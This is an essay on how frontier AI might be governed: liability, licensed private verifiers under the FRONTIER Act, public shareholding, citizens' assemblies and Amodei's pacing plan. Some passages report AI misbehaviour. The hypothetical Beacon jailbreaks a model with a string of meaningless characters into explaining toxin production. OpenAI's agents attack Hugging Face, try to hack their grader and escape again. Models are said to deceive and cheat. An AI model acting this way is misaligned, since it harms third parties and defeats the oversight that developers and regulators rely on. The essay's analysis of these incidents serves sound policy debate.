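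Anyone can download and run an open model, and once a company has published one, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator's check on an open model therefore works only before release, because corrections ordered later won't change the copies people already have. Developers of open models have good reason to fear such a check, since a regulator that gets only one chance will probably be cautious.

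### Making developers pay for harm

Under liability law, a developer can release what it likes but must pay afterwards for the damage. In principle, this gives the developer a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no regulator has thought of.

American law already requires companies to take reasonable care, and Hadfield and Freedman note that people are suing AI developers over self-harm they blame on chatbots. The injured person generally has to show that the company was careless. It is hard to say what a careful company would have done with a new technology, and courts often look at what similar companies do. If every developer has cut its testing to keep up with the others, each can cite the others' practices as evidence that it behaved normally.

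No-fault liability avoids this difficulty because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* explains that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies a no-fault system to software, including AI. Under this system, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so it can't save money by matching its rivals' low standards.

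Neither kind of liability does much about a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Insurance could cover part of the gap, but Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is responsible for what. Even then, somebody has to find out before an accident which developers are careful.

### Private regulators with public goals

In a regulatory market, competing private organisations do that job. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) develops a proposal that the pair first published in December 2019, when OpenAI's latest language model was GPT-2. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and helps to run Anthropic, a company that the proposed system would regulate.

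Hadfield and Clark think existing approaches suffer from a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that governments lack the knowledge to turn a goal such as "safe AI" into technical requirements and keep those requirements up to date. The democratic deficit arises if industry, which has the knowledge, writes the standards, because people who don't answer to the public then make choices about values.

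Some standards involve little disagreement about goals. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, published rules for building steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone wanted the explosions to stop, so engineers could settle the rules. Hadfield and Clark contrast these rules with a 2021 report on bias in AI from the International Organization for Standardization, which offers statistical measures of unfairness. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, and elsewhere in the economy legislators, judges and juries decide what does.

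Almost everyone wants to prevent a biological weapon, so that case looks more like the boiler. But people can disagree about how much risk to accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research.

Under the proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every developer must hire one, but may choose which and may switch. The regulators compete on cost and convenience. The government checks their results and can suspend or revoke their licences, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Freedman call these regulators independent verification organisations. They compare the arrangement to American stockbroking, where a private body writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a federal agency.

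Hadfield and Clark think the competition would attract money and talent to oversight. They think governments can't hire enough engineers or take the financial risks needed to invent oversight methods as advanced as the models, which AI companies spend billions making more capable. If these methods had a guaranteed market, investors would pay to develop them, and engineers could leave AI companies to start verification firms.

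### How a developer would pass through the system

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create licensed verifiers at the federal level. Under the bill, an imaginary developer, Alder, could go through a test from Hadfield and Clark, who use biological weapons as their example.

Alder has earned more than $5 billion in the past three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, so it must hire a verifier. The government has announced that it wants high confidence that terrorists and other private groups can't use a model to help them make certain toxins, even with the best known methods of bypassing its safeguards. A group of experts decides what "high confidence" means in practice and revises its answer as those methods improve.

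Three organisations apply for licences. Each submits a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with new technology, and must prove that it is independent of the AI industry. Two receive licences. Alder compares their prices and hires one, Beacon.

Alder must give Beacon access to its records, staff and systems, including models it uses only internally. Beacon's testers try to make the newest model explain how to produce a toxin. The model refuses at first but answers when they add a string of apparently meaningless characters to the question. Beacon sends its report to Alder and the Commerce Department at the same time, so Alder can't persuade Beacon to soften the finding before the department sees it. Alder makes the fix Beacon recommends in the report, and Beacon tests the model again. Beacon must report at least every six months for as long as it works for Alder.

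If Alder refuses to fix the flaw and the flaw creates an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary can suspend or restrict Alder's work. If Beacon misses the flaw and the government finds it, Beacon may lose its licence unless it shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that Alder didn't make.

That defence gives Beacon a strong reason to report what it finds. It may also encourage Beacon to report too much, since a verifier that lists every conceivable weakness is protected whichever one turns out to matter.

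The bill also leaves some choices about values to verifiers and officials. It treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier and an official would have to decide how much medical progress justifies a small chance of mass death. Hadfield and Clark want a democratic government to answer that sort of question in advance.

The timetable is slow. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. A developer could then wait until a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, and the first report might take another six months. These steps could add up to two years, or about four generations of models, plus however long the licensing takes. In September 2026 the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

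### Verifiers who need customers

Beacon's income depends on the company it checks. Hadfield and Clark raise this problem themselves and cite two past failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies rated the safety of investments without formal government oversight and without being held accountable for their mistakes. In the Boeing case, the FAA relied heavily on the company to certify its own systems and had too little money to supervise it properly.

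They answer that the government must audit the verifiers and be willing to shut bad ones down. They argue that this is easier than ordinary regulation because officials can watch five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 AI companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, because there are only about six big American developers and the government would have roughly as many verifiers to watch as companies.

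The small number of customers also gives each one power over its verifier. If three verifiers share six developers equally, a verifier that loses one client loses half its income. Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators, and six companies are not many more.

Measuring the results is harder still. A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, because there are many cars and crashes are fairly common. But suppose one AI verifier leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a laxer one leaves 2%. The first has a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years and the second has a 90% chance, so the government would learn almost nothing from a clean record about which is better. To find out what the verifiers had missed, it would have to attack the models itself, but it hired the verifiers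 because it lacked the expertise to do that.

Anthropic's framework contains partial remedies. An agency could rate verifiers on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. A verifier that can't lose a client by being strict has much less reason to be lenient. Random assignment would reduce the price competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, though verifiers would still compete for high ratings. That seems worthwhile when there are so few developers and so much is at stake.

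Companies can also meet a rule's requirements without achieving its purpose. The FRONTIER Act requires some developers to hire an auditor to check whether they followed their own safety plans. This applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years but are too small to need a licensed verifier. A company with a vague plan would find this audit easy to pass. The largest developers face a harder test, because their verifiers must also judge whether the plan is good enough.

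Setting precise numerical requirements doesn't necessarily make models safer. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A developer could train its model to pass such a test without making it much safer in other situations. Private verifiers could change their questions often and keep them secret, which is an advantage over a published standard.

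Companies can influence the system earlier, when they help design it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed framework and found that it gave far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure risk or who would assess it.

### A reward for being checked

A bill in Ohio would use liability law to encourage verification. According to Hadfield and Freedman, if a developer submitted to a licensed verifier, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have to rebut that presumption to win.

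The presumption gives a company a financial reason to be verified, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and an injured person would have a 60% chance of winning in court. The developer's expected liability is $120 million. If the presumption cuts that 60% chance to 20%, expected liability falls to $40 million, so the developer would pay up to $80 million to be verified.

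Suppose the company could halve the chance of an accident by taking a precaution that the verifier doesn't require. The precaution would save the company $60 million without the presumption, but only $20 million with it. The presumption therefore gives companies a reason to join the system but less reason to exceed its requirements.

Offering developers some protection from liability may be reasonable if verification is voluntary and many would otherwise refuse it. It makes little sense if the law already requires verification. Anthropic, which wants compulsory evaluation, says compliance should bring neither immunity nor a presumption against liability.

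### The government as a customer

Governments and companies can also refuse to buy AI from unverified developers. They don't need power over the whole industry to do this, and a buyer as large as the federal government could offer enough business to make verification worthwhile for developers.

But private buyers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank wants a model that handles its data correctly, but it has no special reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a terrorist. A government has that reason, at least in theory. One Project suggests that governments go beyond safety conditions and commission AI for public purposes, as they once did with the internet and GPS, so that developers compete to serve those purposes.

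Government customers can also push developers away from safety. According to One Project, the US defence department labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain because the company refused to remove safeguards, then accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. A department that buys AI for its own work may see safeguards that limit that work as defects. Purchasing conditions are therefore more likely to favour safety if a legislature writes them than if each department writes its own.

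### The government as a shareholder

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put 50% of the largest AI companies' stock into a public national fund through a one-time tax payable in shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the President from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, that would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. The fund would also pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Munis (2026) noted in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet make a profit from which to pay dividends, and that the bill had no cosponsors.

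OpenAI's Sam Altman supports public shareholding but not on that scale. He reportedly suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a national fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*.

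Control over safety comes from votes, not from a share of the profits, and 5% of the votes can't stop a release. Even half of the shares may not be enough. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes. To hold half of the votes, the fund would also need half of the founders' special shares.

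A small stake could even make the government less careful. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in any decision about whether to limit an OpenAI release. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, make the same objection to the much larger stake the senator proposes. They argue that Norway's wealth fund hasn't made the oil companies it invests in greener, and that depending on those companies has held back Norway's climate policy. Norway also earns a great deal from its own oil fields, so the fund's shares may not be the main thing holding that policy back.

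A public fund that owned part of every developer could weaken the pressure on each to beat its rivals. Suppose Alder can gain $2 billion in value by rushing out a model, all of it at a rival's expense. Alder's other shareholders want it to rush. A fund that owns half of both companies gains $1 billion on one and loses $1 billion on the other, so it has no financial reason to want the race. But the fund would lose money on every company if a new law slowed the whole industry, so public ownership could also give the government more reason to oppose such a law.

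Government stakes in every competitor might also weaken the competition that keeps prices down and products improving. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder would protect the dominant companies from newcomers. Tech Policy Press recommends a firm rule that public investment does not exempt a company from competition law, liability or safety regulation.

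One Project wants the public's share in AI companies to be large enough to govern them, and to be held by institutions independent of whichever party is in power. Without that independence, a president who disliked a company's safeguards could use the public's shareholder votes to remove them. Sanders's proposed commission offers some protection because Congress would choose the list of candidates, but the president would still pick from it.

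B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones that relying on part-ownership was "sort of accepting defeat on other forms of regulation". Cavello would rather see publicly accountable AI that anyone can use and build on. Sanders and Schneier likewise prefer to tax the companies for revenue and have public institutions develop models that private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Switzerland has built such a model, Apertus, with public computers and properly licensed data. It is more open than the leading commercial models but much less capable, so for now a careless developer could lose very few customers to it.

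## The case for letting citizens' assemblies set the limits

The FRONTIER Act would leave verifiers and officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. Advocates of citizens' assemblies think ordinary people should make such decisions, once they have had time to study the issues. A citizens' assembly is a representative body of people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and then make recommendations or decisions. According to DemNext's *AI Governance*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 such bodies by November 2021.

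### How an assembly works

Audrey Tang organised a citizens' assembly in 2024 as Taiwan's digital minister. Scammers were using AI to impersonate Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in online advertisements. As Tang describes it, 200,000 text messages went to random phone numbers, asking what the country should do. Thousands of people volunteered, and a second lottery picked 447 who were representative of the population. They talked in 44 online rooms, and software combined their proposals the same day. They wanted platforms to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and pay for the losses that unsolicited deepfakes caused. They also wanted the government to slow down any service that refused to comply. About 85% of the members agreed, and parliament passed a law with support from several parties.

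Assemblies that meet in person usually take several weekends. Members hear from experts who disagree with one another, and can question them. Trained facilitators lead discussions in small groups so that a few confident speakers don't take over. The members then draft proposals and vote on them.

A lottery doesn't need to select many people to reflect a clear majority. If 60% of the public would support a rule, there is a 97% chance that most of a random group of 100 would too. But a minority that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no members in that group. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests using AI to combine the views of far more people. That would enlarge the sample, but people who only send in an opinion don't have to hear the evidence or answer anyone who disagrees.

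Most people also ignore the invitation. Organisers can match the volunteers to the population by age, sex and region, but people who will give up a weekend to discuss AI probably have stronger feelings about it than their neighbours.

### Why advocates prefer a lottery to an election

Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, thinks elections favour people who are willing to lie and good at stirring up fear. Qubit's *Létezik demokrácia választás nélkül?* (2026), a Hungarian article on democracy without elections, reports his view. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, argues in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that assembly members have less reason to listen to lobbyists because they can't be re-elected and so don't need campaign money.

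Members also have more reason than voters to learn about the subject. In an assembly of 101 people, a member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. In an equally close election with ten million voters, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. In most elections it is far smaller, so a voter who never reads about AI testing is behaving sensibly.

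Choosing members by lottery would also weaken the structural power of business that Lindblom described, because assembly members have no office to lose if investment falls. The government that has to carry out their decision can still lose office, so the pressure returns unless the decision is binding.

The fear of losing office can also be useful. Landemore wants to replace elected legislatures altogether, and The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of her latest book, accuses her of trying to save democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". Citizens could not vote out representatives chosen by lottery. An assembly on AI could avoid this problem by working alongside a parliament. Most of the assembly promoters interviewed for Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) prefer to leave the final decision to elected politicians.

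Americans seem to like the idea. One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% supported citizen panels helping to set the rules for AI, though most of the designs below would give such panels a much larger role.

### A witness for the whole world

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for choosing citizens by lottery to govern AI. Landemore and Tang returned to the idea in September 2026, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. They argue that evaluators a developer hires to apply limits it wrote itself can't reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government.

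Proponents want the pace of frontier AI development to be set by an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of developers and governments. Every competitor could also trust the assembly's account of what the others were doing. Developers would comply because they trusted that the others were complying, just as players in a stag hunt cooperate when they trust each other to do so.

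A lottery is attractive here because neither Washington nor Beijing would pick the members. But if 1,000 members mirrored the world's population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. American companies would have to accept the judgement of a group that was 96% foreign, and the Chinese members might be afraid to contradict their government. The members would also depend on what the evaluators told them, so they couldn't vouch for a Chinese developer unless it admitted evaluators as well.

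In August, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a route to a global assembly in three tiers:

- Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do.
- People would then discuss and correct the resulting draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, change or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene it.

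Landemore would prefer to start with meetings in person, but she thinks there may not be time. Her faster route gives the companies a large role in a process meant to set limits on them. She recognises part of this problem, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, so a model that summarised humanity's answers might distort them.

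No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which gained influence over decades. She expects those who refuse to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable deals on chips and computing power. The threat of losing chip deals is weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. Influence that takes decades to build is also poorly suited to a danger that she thinks may leave too little time for meetings in person.

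### An assembly with a technical body

One Project proposes a permanent Global AI Assembly, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members chosen by lottery would decide which risks are unacceptable, which safeguards developers must have and what they must disclose. A technical body answerable to the assembly would turn those decisions into standards. The citizens might decide, for example, that no model may give useful help with a biological weapon, and the technical body would work out how to test for that. Separate assemblies in cities and states would decide local questions, such as whether to allow a data centre.

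Existing governments would do most of the enforcing. They could restrict a developer's access to advanced chips, use laws such as the European Union's AI Act, tax automation, or use the votes that come with the public's shares in AI companies. One Project argues that this could work without China, because a few democratic states control the supply of chips.

These penalties are strong enough to change a developer's behaviour, even in a prisoner's dilemma. But governments, not the assembly, would have to impose them, and a government afraid of losing AI investment or falling behind China could decline to. One Project says the assembly's rules would be binding but doesn't explain what would make governments enforce them.

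### A council that chooses constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a smaller and more practical plan for the United States. Leading developers write documents, often called constitutions, that describe the values and priorities they want their models to follow, and use these documents in training. Frazier would let a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions. Federal agencies would then buy only models that followed one of them.

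Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations, universities and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would analyse the submissions. It could also reconvene the council if advances in AI meant that a constitution no longer worked.

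A developer could refuse and give up its federal contracts. Frazier thinks few would and expects many private customers to prefer the approved models too. The plan needs no treaty and no new power over private sales, so it would be much easier to start than a global assembly.

It would also do much less, because a constitution affects how a model behaves but doesn't determine how long a company tests the model, what the company discloses or when it stops training. A developer could also pick the least demanding of the three constitutions, so the council would have to make sure that even that one was good enough. Members have no donors, but they can still be swayed by the experts from government and industry who would prepare the briefing, and much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies.

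### How much power to hand over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such plans. It is based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. On this scale, control over a decision passes from whoever makes it now, such as a company or a regulator, to a democratic process. The example in the table below, about testing before release, is invented.

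| Level | Who decides | How long must a developer test a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | The company picks a period |
| 1 | The company, after hearing the public | An assembly suggests six months, and the company does what it likes with the suggestion |
| 2 | The public, unless the company objects | The assembly's six-month rule takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
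| 3 | The public | The company must follow the rule if it is lawful and feasible |
| 4 | The public, at times fixed in advance | A new assembly meets automatically whenever a model passes a certain level of capability |
| 5 | The public, which also controls the process | Citizens' bodies decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

Landemore's global constitution would be at about Level 1, since governments and companies could ignore it. Frazier's council would have roughly Level 4 power over what federal agencies buy, because a new council would meet every two years and its choice would stand. The council would have no power over what developers sell to everyone else. One Project wants at least Level 3 for the whole industry.

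A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process with badly informed members binds everyone to a bad decision, so they also assess the quality of the process. The members should be representative and well informed, and should weigh reasons instead of just voting. Their decision should have real content, outsiders should be able to follow how the members reached it, and the process should resist manipulation.

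Two other sets of criteria concern conditions outside the meetings. The company or government must be able to commit publicly to the result, fit the process into its normal work and bind itself legally or technically. The public must know about the process, accept it as legitimate, be willing to take part and be able to hold those responsible to account.

Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes are less of a burden than complying with regulation later, being broken up or losing the public's trust. This argument may persuade some companies, but it also gives them a motive to set up a Level 1 assembly in the hope of avoiding a law.

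### What became of earlier assemblies' proposals

Ireland is the advocates' favourite example. Its constitution had banned almost all abortions since 1983, and politicians avoided the subject. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge. After five weekends, 64% of members voted to make abortion lawful regardless of the reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the proposals, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66% to 34%. Abortion on request up to 12 weeks became legal in January 2019.

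One Project credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking decades of deadlock on abortion and same-sex marriage. That is fair, but the assembly on abortion could only advise, and changing the constitution took a referendum. Campaigners had also worked on the issue for decades, and public opinion had already moved. Nor does an assembly's support guarantee that a referendum will pass. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on the family and care that followed from another assembly's work, though the government had altered the assembly's proposal on care.

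One Project also wrongly describes the recommendations of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate as binding. The convention's 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that these would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three immediately, and the government weakened many of the others. For instance, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

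Estimates of how many proposals were implemented vary widely. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, puts the share at over 60%. In March 2021, as parliament took up the main climate bill, the French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals unchanged, modified 37% and rejected 53%. Even counting every modified proposal as a success, the total is 47%. Later measures may have raised it, but a figure above 60% must include many proposals that the government heavily changed.

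Limits on AI developers would look more like the French convention's proposals than the Irish assembly's. The Irish assembly answered one question, and voters could then say yes or no. The French convention produced a long list of measures that would impose costs on particular industries, and ministers and legislators could weaken them one at a time.

Taiwan offers a more encouraging case, because its assembly recommended penalties for technology companies. Tang reports that advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94% by 2025. But Tang organised the assembly, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of its measures from that of the government's other work against fraud. Also, hardly anyone defends scam advertisements, while many people would lose something if AI developers slowed down.

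### What citizens can judge, and how quickly

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one species to another. Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared that the work would release new diseases. The city convened a board of ordinary people, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, as Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

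City officials appointed these people rather than choosing them by lottery, but the case still shows that non-specialists can handle a difficult new science. It offers little evidence of what would happen if they disagreed with the specialists, because their safeguards closely resembled those that scientists had already proposed.

The blog post *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable levels of risk, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to investigating the cause of a technical accident, which requires specialists and speed, and may involve information too dangerous to share with a hundred people.

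When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could have waited for an assembly to meet. But a year earlier, an assembly could have set rules for when a developer must stop training after an incident, and it could have judged later whether OpenAI stopped soon enough. For emergencies, the post recommends that citizens set the limits in advance and officials act quickly within them.

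Values and facts are harder to separate than this division of labour suggests. Suppose citizens say they would accept a one in a million chance of catastrophe each year. If experts' estimates of the risk range from one in ten to one in a billion, the decision depends on which experts the regulator believes. Citizens could help by also saying who bears the burden of proof. For example, they could say that a developer must wait until it can show that the risk is below their limit.

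One Project says that an assembly can produce a policy in weeks. Taiwan's assembly needed only a day of discussion, but the French convention took nine months, and Irish law changed more than two years after the assembly on abortion first met. A slow assembly could still set lasting limits on risk, but it could not keep approving individual models, because the leading model changes every few months.

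### Who chooses the question

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes AI companies for asking people how they would adjust the technology but never whether anyone should build it. It argues that any legitimate process for something so important would begin by deciding whether to build it. Whoever writes a citizens' assembly's question can rule out the answers they fear most, even if a fair lottery chooses the members and their discussion is excellent.

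Frazier's council would have this weakness, since it could choose among constitutions but not decide that a model was too dangerous to exist. One Project's assembly could ban a kind of AI by declaring its risks unacceptable. Landemore's consultation would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", so they could at least answer "nothing".

Belgium's German-speaking region has a more general solution, a permanent citizens' council set up in 2019. The council chooses the topics for new assemblies and checks what politicians do with the results. Brussels instead seats 45 citizens with 15 members of parliament, according to Internazionale. Some of the politicians who must act on the proposals therefore help write them, but they may also steer the discussion.

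### Whether decisions about AI need more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against involving more people more deeply in more decisions about AI. He doubts that these decisions generally need that kind of democratic approval. He also thinks wide participation would duplicate existing institutions and take so much time and money that it would create injustices of its own. He would rather democratize the agencies that already govern.

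His first point is persuasive for most uses of AI, such as a shop's stock-control software, which no assembly needs to approve. A frontier developer is different if it exposes people who never bought its products to a risk of catastrophe. That is a good reason for public control, but an elected legislature and a competent agency could provide it. An assembly would duplicate their work only if they are already doing it. The objection about the burden on citizens is weaker against a lottery, because only the few hundred people selected would have to do the work, though it would take a lot of their time.

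The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on lotteries and deliberation, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Assemblies do have a weakness here, because when the members go home they leave behind a report but no organisation to campaign for it. A union or a protest movement can keep up the pressure for years. Ireland had such a movement, and an assembly on AI would probably need one too if its proposals were expensive for developers.

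### Turning a recommendation into a rule

Assemblies have changed the law when those with legal power adopted their proposals, as voters did in Ireland, parliament in Taiwan and the city council in Cambridge. An assembly on AI would need similar backing, which could be committed before the result is known. For example, a parliament could decide in advance that the assembly's limits will take effect unless parliament votes them down within 60 days. Legislators who wanted to protect a developer would then have to do so in public.

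That arrangement might fail in the United States. The Constitution specifies who may appoint officials with significant legal authority, and it doesn't mention lotteries. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring an agency either to adopt the assembly's limits as its own rules or to publish its reasons for refusing. The agency could still refuse, but it would have to defend its reasons in court if someone challenged them.

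## The case for restraint agreed among developers, and the antitrust objection

Legislatures, agencies and citizens' assemblies all need time to act, and Amodei doubts there is enough. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wants AI companies to set standards together while lawmakers work, because "passing laws can take time". The companies know their own models best and could start at once. But they would be writing their own rules, and an agreement between rivals to slow down may violate antitrust law.

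### How a race to the top is meant to work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how Anthropic tries to make its competitors more careful. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that its rivals can adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry.

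None of this requires trust or an agreement, but it works only if the reward for a practice exceeds its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hosting outside evaluators costs a developer $50 million a year, and that without them it would lose researchers it would pay $200 million to keep. The developer will host the evaluators, but it wouldn't accept a six-month delay that costs $10 billion just to keep the same researchers.

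Safety frameworks, which are easy to write, have spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind the next May. The hardest part of Anthropic's framework to keep was its pledge to pause, which the company has since dropped.

Recruits can also reward a company for a reputation it no longer deserves, because they can't see inside it before they join. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, saying that neither was acting responsibly. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice it is proud of, and that other companies may then overestimate how much talented people care about that practice.

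Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one on safety and one on capability. To influence safety, it stays near the front on capability, which pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei admits this tension, writing that a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can still set an example to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues that if so, Anthropic has less excuse for trying to be first. He also thinks the safety standard that Anthropic calls the top is still far too low.

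Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if it has, nobody can tell from that record whether Anthropic has made the industry safer or mostly sped it up, because nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

### A plan to slow the frontier

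On 12 September 2026 Amodei went beyond setting an example and published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

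Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he gets from the July incident to that forecast. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. This is a fair objection to his dates and dollar figure, but it weakens the case for caution less, because nobody at OpenAI had intended the agents to get out.

His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

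- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with those that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

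By pacing, he means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

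The November sequel outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the proposals, a developer would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and a government could block the training or the internal use. A ban on sales alone would not cover internal use.

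### What the other companies promised

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, responded favourably on the day the first essay appeared, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI, too, would admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

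Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman made a concrete promise, but it was about inspection rather than speed. Under Musk's version, most of the race would continue, because each company would still need to keep up with models its rivals were using in secret.

Companies have briefly slowed down without any agreement. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July attack, and in late September Fortune reported that agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training a second time. In a November post quoted by Hot Air, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

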